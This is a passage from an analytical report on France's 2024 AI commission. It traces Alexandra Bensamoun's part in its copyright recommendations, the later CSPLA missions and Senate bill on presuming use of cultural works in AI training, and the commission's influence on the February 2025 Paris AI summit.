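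Her earlier work is a better clue. Her 2020 report with Joëlle Farchy had already linked transparency to payment for rights holders, and it sorted questions into "upstream" and "downstream", as the commission's section on protected works does. The resemblance is only partial, because the downstream question in 2020 was who owns AI output, whereas the commission discussed how to label it. The commission also used the two words when writing about chips and cloud computing, so they aren't distinctive.

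At the March hearing, Bensamoun said her first aim on the commission had been to make culture's voice heard. She had argued that nobody could build an AI industry by cutting out one part of its value chain, the people whose works are used to train the models. She called it a challenge to get four recommendations on culture, and a fifth on employment, into a general report on AI. She thanked the other members for understanding what was at stake for culture and for seeing why it made sense to avoid lawsuits like those in the United States. The commission made a similar case for the European market in lawful data.

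She was more open about disagreements in June 2024. At the hearing minuted by Ville de Paris, she told councillors that the members' different positions had made things difficult at times, and that it had taken much explanation and discussion to produce what she called a very balanced report. She didn't say who had disagreed or about what. Transparency is a likely subject, since members from Google, Meta and Mistral worked for companies that would have to disclose their training sources, but this is an inference. None of the other members has confirmed her account in the reports of these hearings.

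The details she gave the deputies may be the strongest evidence. She said the €60 million in recommendation 21 would go into a priority fund for innovation and the adoption of AI, which the EU could extend through its Creative Europe programme. The fund would support audits of AI models and databases for checking facts. The English edition's passage on recommendation 21 mentions neither this fund nor the one-year deadline for the heritage platform. Bensamoun evidently knew the proposals in more detail than that edition gives. She may have drafted them, or she may have seen other people's working papers.

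### Other contributors

According to the Assemblée nationale, every member gave the report general approval, and the heading of its 26 March record refers to it as the co-chairs' report ("leur rapport"). Neither fact shows who drafted the sections on culture, but both are reasons not to credit those sections to one person.

The report also shows the influence of the culture ministry's expert group. The economist Antonin Bergeaud, who sat on that group with Bensamoun, calculated how exposed artistic jobs were to AI, and Recommendation 8 rests partly on his analysis. The commission named another member, Benoît Carré, among the artists who already used AI. Bensamoun's task was to bring the group's work to the commission, and these links suggest that she did. They also show that part of the material came from other people.

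The rapporteurs may also have contributed cultural expertise. One of them, Philippe Chantepie, is probably the economist who has written about the cultural industries, but the commission listed its rapporteurs without their posts. In a chart of its expertise, the commission counted 23 people, apparently out of its thirty members and rapporteurs, under "ethics, society and creation". That category is too broad to show how many of them knew about copyright.

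The commission also received the main argument for transparency from the creative industries, which sent it to both co-chairs in September 2023. Bensamoun may have persuaded the other members to accept it, but it was already common in the cultural sector.

The transparency obligation came from the EU's AI Act, not from the commission. Representatives of the EU's member states approved the Act's text in February 2024, and the European Parliament adopted it on 13 March, the day the commission submitted its report. France would have had to apply the obligation even without recommendation 17. The commission could only influence how France applied it, by calling for standards, infrastructure and regular evaluation. It also supported broader transparency about AI-generated content than the AI Act required.

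Bensamoun also told the Paris councillors that she had worked with members of the European Parliament to promote transparency. She didn't name them or say when this happened, and Parliament had already added a disclosure requirement to its draft of the AI Act in May 2023, before the commission existed. If her account is right, that work may have mattered more than recommendation 17, because the AI Act binds developers and the recommendation does not. But influence on a European law would not show who wrote the French report.

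### Bensamoun's summary and the published text

In June 2024, Bensamoun summed up the report's position on culture as three principles: authorisation, remuneration and transparency. The first two go further than the report's text.

On authorisation, the commission accepted the exception, so a developer with lawful access needs permission only if the rightsholder has opted out. Bensamoun herself criticised the exception. She told the deputies that the EU had added it rather surreptitiously while the cultural sector was focused on other articles, and that people had presented it as a measure for medical research. The commission did not repeat this criticism.

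At the March hearing, Bensamoun said that the report restated the principle of remuneration very clearly. That is true of the chapter on artists, where the commission called fair payment for human creation essential if the cultural sector was to accept AI, but not of the legal section on training data. There, the commission said that opting out "may" help rights holders regain the power to negotiate payment, and that they could grant permission in return for payment "where appropriate". None of the four recommendations mentions payment.

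Transparency is the principle the text supports best, despite the concession on confidentiality. But Bensamoun overstated the law behind it when she told the councillors that the AI Act now obliged developers to list the protected sources they had used. The Act requires a sufficiently detailed summary of training content, and in spring 2024 nobody had yet settled how detailed it had to be.

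## What did the report lead to, in copyright policy and at the February 2025 Paris summit?

The report's best-documented effect was on copyright policy. The culture ministry cited recommendation 17 when it ordered two expert missions, and it gave Bensamoun a leading role in both. One of them produced the idea behind a bill that the Senate passed in April 2026, but the National Assembly had not debated it by late November. The report influenced the Paris summit mainly through two commission members, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné.

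### The culture ministry's two missions

In 2024, Culture Minister Rachida Dati asked the CSPLA for two studies. When the Ministère de la Culture announced them, it quoted the report's recommendation 17 and presented the studies as a response to it. This links the studies directly to the report, although the ministry would probably have needed similar advice anyway. The EU's new AI Office was about to write a template for the summaries that the AI Act requires from developers, and France needed a negotiating position.

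The first mission was to work out what developers should disclose in each cultural sector. Dati gave it to Bensamoun and Frédéric Pascal, a professor specialising in AI. The second was to find ways to guarantee rights holders' control over their works and to study the economics of access to cultural data. Bensamoun shared it with Joëlle Farchy, her co-author from 2020.

Bensamoun was now advising on how to carry out a policy she had helped recommend. In June 2024 she told the Ville de Paris hearing that the commission's recommendations were already being put into effect.

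### What developers should disclose

Bensamoun wrote the first report with Lionel Ferreira of the Conseil d'État, and Pascal assisted them. Bensamoun and Ferreira (2024) said in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* that they were building on the commission's thinking about transparency.

Some developers took the AI Act's phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" to mean a short list of their main data sources. Bensamoun and Ferreira answered that the summary exists to help rights holders enforce their rights, so it is detailed enough only if it does that. They compared training a model to cooking, and said developers should publish the full list of ingredients (the content) but could keep the recipe (how they filtered and processed it) secret.

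They wanted more detail where the legal risk was greater. General information would be enough for works in the public domain. For material taken from the internet, developers would have to publish the web addresses and the dates they collected it. They would also have to name a contact person and disclose any commercial agreements.

This went further than the March 2024 report, in which the commission had let developers disclose confidential details only to people with an interest in the matter. Bensamoun defended the stricter position in a 2025 interview with the law journal La Semaine juridique, arguing that companies could hardly claim trade secrecy when they trained on shared collections such as Common Crawl.

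The legal argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Under the AI Act's preamble, the summary should be generally complete in its content, which supports Bensamoun and Ferreira, but developers can cite the preamble's example of what they could provide, a list of the main datasets. Bensamoun and Ferreira also acknowledged a practical drawback of the proposal, which is that a photographer might find a website on the list even though the developer had filtered out its pictures before training.

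The template that the European Commission published in July 2025 required much less. The deputy Emmanuel Maurel quoted its main rule on scraped content in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (2026). Developers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

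A photographer's small personal website would probably not appear on such a list. A photographer who posts on a large platform might see the platform's name there, but still couldn't tell whether the developer had used their pictures. France had taken Bensamoun's report to the European level, according to La Semaine juridique, but on this point France largely failed to get what she wanted.

Maurel shared Bensamoun's aims and criticised the 10% threshold as unexplained, but he thought the word "summary" ruled out a complete list, which weakens her reading of the law. Bensamoun told deputies in February 2026 that the phrase showed signs of lobbying.

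### Payment and proof

The second mission ended in June 2025 with separate legal and economic reports. Bensamoun wrote the legal one with Julie Groffe-Charrier, a law lecturer, and Farchy and Bastien Blain wrote the economic one. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier's *Rapport de mission sur la rémunération des contenus culturels* (2025) concluded that developers should negotiate licences with rights holders.

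They considered several alternatives, including a legal licence, which lets developers use works without asking as long as they pay. They rejected it because they wanted rights holders to remain able to refuse. Collecting societies could also negotiate, but only for rights holders who chose to be represented. The authors expected prices to depend partly on the developer's size. This partly answers whether a start-up would pay as much as Google, which the commission had left open, although publishers would not have to charge start-ups less.

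Because rights holders can rarely prove that a developer used their work, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier also suggested several legal tools. A mediator could pass information between the two sides while keeping it confidential. Courts could order developers to disclose evidence, and rights holders could sue as a group.

Their most influential proposal was a rebuttable presumption of use. A photographer who sued would only have to show serious signs making it plausible that the developer had used the pictures. The court would then assume this was true unless the developer proved otherwise.

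### The Senate's bill

In early June 2025, the culture and economy ministries opened talks between rights holders and AI companies. In February, Bensamoun had called for political support for such a dialogue, but that doesn't show that the ministries acted on her advice. The talks ended in November without agreement on payment, after five plenary and forty bilateral meetings.

Three senators had already held about fifty hearings that spring and published their findings in July in *Rapport d'information fait au nom de la commission de la culture* (Evren, Darcos and Ouzoulias, 2025). They proposed to wait for the talks and, if those failed, to introduce a bill creating a presumption of use. If that also failed, they wanted to tax AI companies' French revenue to compensate the cultural sector.

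They introduced the bill with three colleagues on 12 December. In *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation des contenus culturels*, Darcos, Evren and colleagues (2025) stated that they were following a proposal from the CSPLA mission led by Bensamoun and Farchy. They did not mention the March 2024 report, and none of that report's four recommendations on culture included a presumption. The commission therefore influenced the bill indirectly, through a recommendation that helped bring about the mission, which then proposed the presumption.

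The senators also loosened the test. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier had required "serious" signs, but the bill accepts any sign that makes it plausible the work was used. The senators' examples include a model that reproduces extracts from a work, one that imitates an author's style, and technical studies of where a developer gets its data. Some of these are stronger evidence than others. A model that reproduces a long passage word for word must have had access to a copy of it, but a picture in a photographer's style may draw more on work by the photographer's imitators.

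The Conseil d'État gave its opinion on the bill on 19 March 2026, at the Senate's request. It found no conflict with the constitution or with EU law, because member states set their own rules of evidence. It also pointed out that the court would presume use, not infringement, so a developer could still rely on the text and data mining exception.

The Senate's culture committee followed the Conseil d'État's advice on the wording, according to *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (Sénat, 2026). The committee limited the presumption to civil cases, clarified that it covered providers of both AI models and the systems built on them, and extended it to pending cases. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April. A law journal editorial, *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), described the vote as the end of a cycle that had included the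 June 2025 report to the CSPLA.

#### Opposition from AI companies

AI companies objected that nobody could prove that a particular work was missing from billions of pieces of data, and predicted many lawsuits. Maurel, who steered the bill through committee in the National Assembly, replied that companies are responsible for knowing what data they use. He thought lawsuits were too expensive for rights holders to bring lightly, and expected developers to buy licences to avoid them.

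His first answer works better for future models than for existing ones. A developer can start keeping records now but can't always reconstruct what it collected years ago. The Senate's version would apply to pending cases about older models.

Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reported in November that the opponents included Mistral and Afnum, a digital industry trade association. In January 2026, Mistral's head of public affairs had told deputies that the text and data mining exception allowed the company to train its models. This position fits Bensamoun's account of disagreements on the commission, but it doesn't show what the two Mistral founders on the panel had said.

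#### Delay in the National Assembly

The National Assembly's culture committee approved the Senate's text unchanged, but deputies ran out of time to debate it in June, according to Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale*. The Socialist group then put it on the agenda for 19 November, a day when an opposition group chooses what the Assembly debates.

The committee adopted a compromise amendment the day before (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The far-right Rassemblement national then proposed a series of changes to it. Burnod (2026, *PPL Darcos*) described this as an attempt to slow the bill down, following a similar one by the group of President Macron's party. Deputies ran out of time again (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée*).

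An EU court case may matter more than the bill. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the text and data mining exception covers training a chatbot on press content. In June 2026 Maurel expected a ruling in early 2027. If the EU court rules that the exception doesn't cover such training, developers will need permission even from publishers who never opted out, and proof of use will matter much more. If it rules that the exception does, the presumption will mainly help rights holders who opted out or whose work the developer obtained illegally.

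In a resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called for a similar presumption where AI companies are not fully transparent.

### Works made with AI

Bensamoun's next report for the CSPLA dealt with AI output. The media news site ElectronLibre named her as the report's author. According to *Créer avec l'IA* (Wery, 2026), the report went before the CSPLA on 9 July 2026 and recommended neither a new definition of originality nor a special right for AI-generated material.

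It divided such material into "hybrid" works and "synthetic" material, which a machine generates without significant human involvement. Copyright can protect a hybrid work if a person made free and creative choices in producing it, much as it protects a photograph despite the camera's role, but it can't protect synthetic material. In 2020 Bensamoun and Farchy had kept a special right as a fallback, so she had become more confident in existing law. But she raised the possibility of charging for the use of purely synthetic content and paying the money into a fund for creators.

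None of this came from recommendation 17, which was about training data. It continued work that Bensamoun had begun before the commission existed.

### The heritage platform and the market for data

It is unclear whether the government built the heritage platform in recommendation 16, which Bensamoun had hoped would be running within a year. In June 2025, fifteen months after the commission submitted its report, she and Groffe-Charrier were still recommending "simplified counters" that would sign licences for rights holders and supply usable data, which suggests that no such service was working on a large scale by then.

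The market in lawful data that the commission had hoped for was also slow to appear. In June 2026, Maurel found only a few licensing agreements, nearly all with the press. His examples were *Le Monde*'s agreement with OpenAI in March 2024 and Agence France-Presse's with Mistral in January 2025. The *Le Monde* agreement dates from the same month as the commission's report, so the report can't have caused it.

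### The commission's members at the Paris summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Macron had made Bouverot, one of the report's two leading authors, his special envoy for the summit. She was therefore in charge of preparing the event where she had hoped to promote the report's plan for world governance. Tisné was the envoy for public-interest AI, one of the summit's five themes. The others were work, innovation and culture, trust, and world governance.

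The results resembled the report to varying degrees:

| Subject | What the commission wanted | What came of it | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| World governance | A World AI Organization with binding standards | A non-binding declaration that about sixty countries signed | Bouverot's role, but a very different result |
| Public-interest fund | €500 million a year | Current AI, a foundation with $400 million at first and a target of $2.5 billion over five years | Strong: Tisné led the project, and the sums are similar |
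| Evaluation | National capacity to test advanced systems | INESIA, a French institute for AI evaluation and security, announced ten days earlier | Resemblance |
| Environment | Lower environmental impact | An international coalition for sustainable AI | Resemblance |
| Open models | Public support for open systems | Support for open tools through Current AI | Through Tisné |
| Computing power | A joint European order, public guarantees and a tax credit | €109 billion in investment pledges for France | Same aim, different means |

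The fund, Current AI, is the strongest evidence of the report's influence. Its target amounts to $500 million a year, close to the figure the commission had proposed, and a member of the commission led the project. However, the money came from governments, foundations and companies, and most of the target had not yet been raised at the launch.

Global governance was the biggest disappointment. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign even a non-binding declaration, so they were unlikely to join an organisation that could set binding rules.

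The report may have strengthened the case for INESIA, but France would have had reasons to create it anyway. Britain and the United States had announced their own AI safety institutes in November 2023, and France had agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate with other countries on the science of AI safety.

The investment pledges had even less to do with the commission's proposals. The largest came from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield, mainly for data centres, and not from the public measures the commission had proposed. The summit may have gone further than the report on the environment, which the commission regretted not covering better.

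#### Other influences on the agenda

The summit was the third in a series, after Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and it inherited their work on safety. The Bletchley meeting led to an international scientific report on AI safety, headed by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio and published shortly before the Paris summit.

The French Parliament's OPECST presented its own report on AI in November 2024. Its rapporteurs, who included the deputy Alexandre Sabatou, wanted the summit to cover AI as a whole instead of concentrating on risks, and wanted a single international organisation under the United Nations to govern AI worldwide. The commission had preferred to start with a coalition of like-minded countries. Both reports recommended a broad agenda, so the summit's breadth is weak evidence that either influenced it. OPECST had heard from the commission's co-chairs in March and may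 have taken some ideas from them.

### Culture at the summit

Culture was part of the summit's programme but featured little in its results. The organisers held a cultural weekend on 8 and 9 February, before the political meetings. The envoy for innovation and culture was Roxanne Varza, who ran Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris. The final declaration mentioned intellectual property only in a list of subjects for further discussion and made no commitment on transparency, permission or payment.

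In an interview that La Semaine juridique published on the summit's first day, Bensamoun said that political support for a dialogue between AI companies and rights holders would be a "strong act". The journal did not report that she was taking part in the summit or had helped to prepare it. In her June 2025 report, she cited the summit only as an example of how AI had become a question of sovereignty.

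### The auditors' verdict on the national strategy

France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes, reviewed the national AI strategy in November 2025. It credited the strategy with strengthening French research and helping AI start-ups grow, but found that too little had been done to spread AI among ordinary businesses and public services. The commission had asked for action in all these areas. Its advice seems to have had the least effect where it required changes across many organisations, while research and start-ups had been priorities of French policy since 2018.
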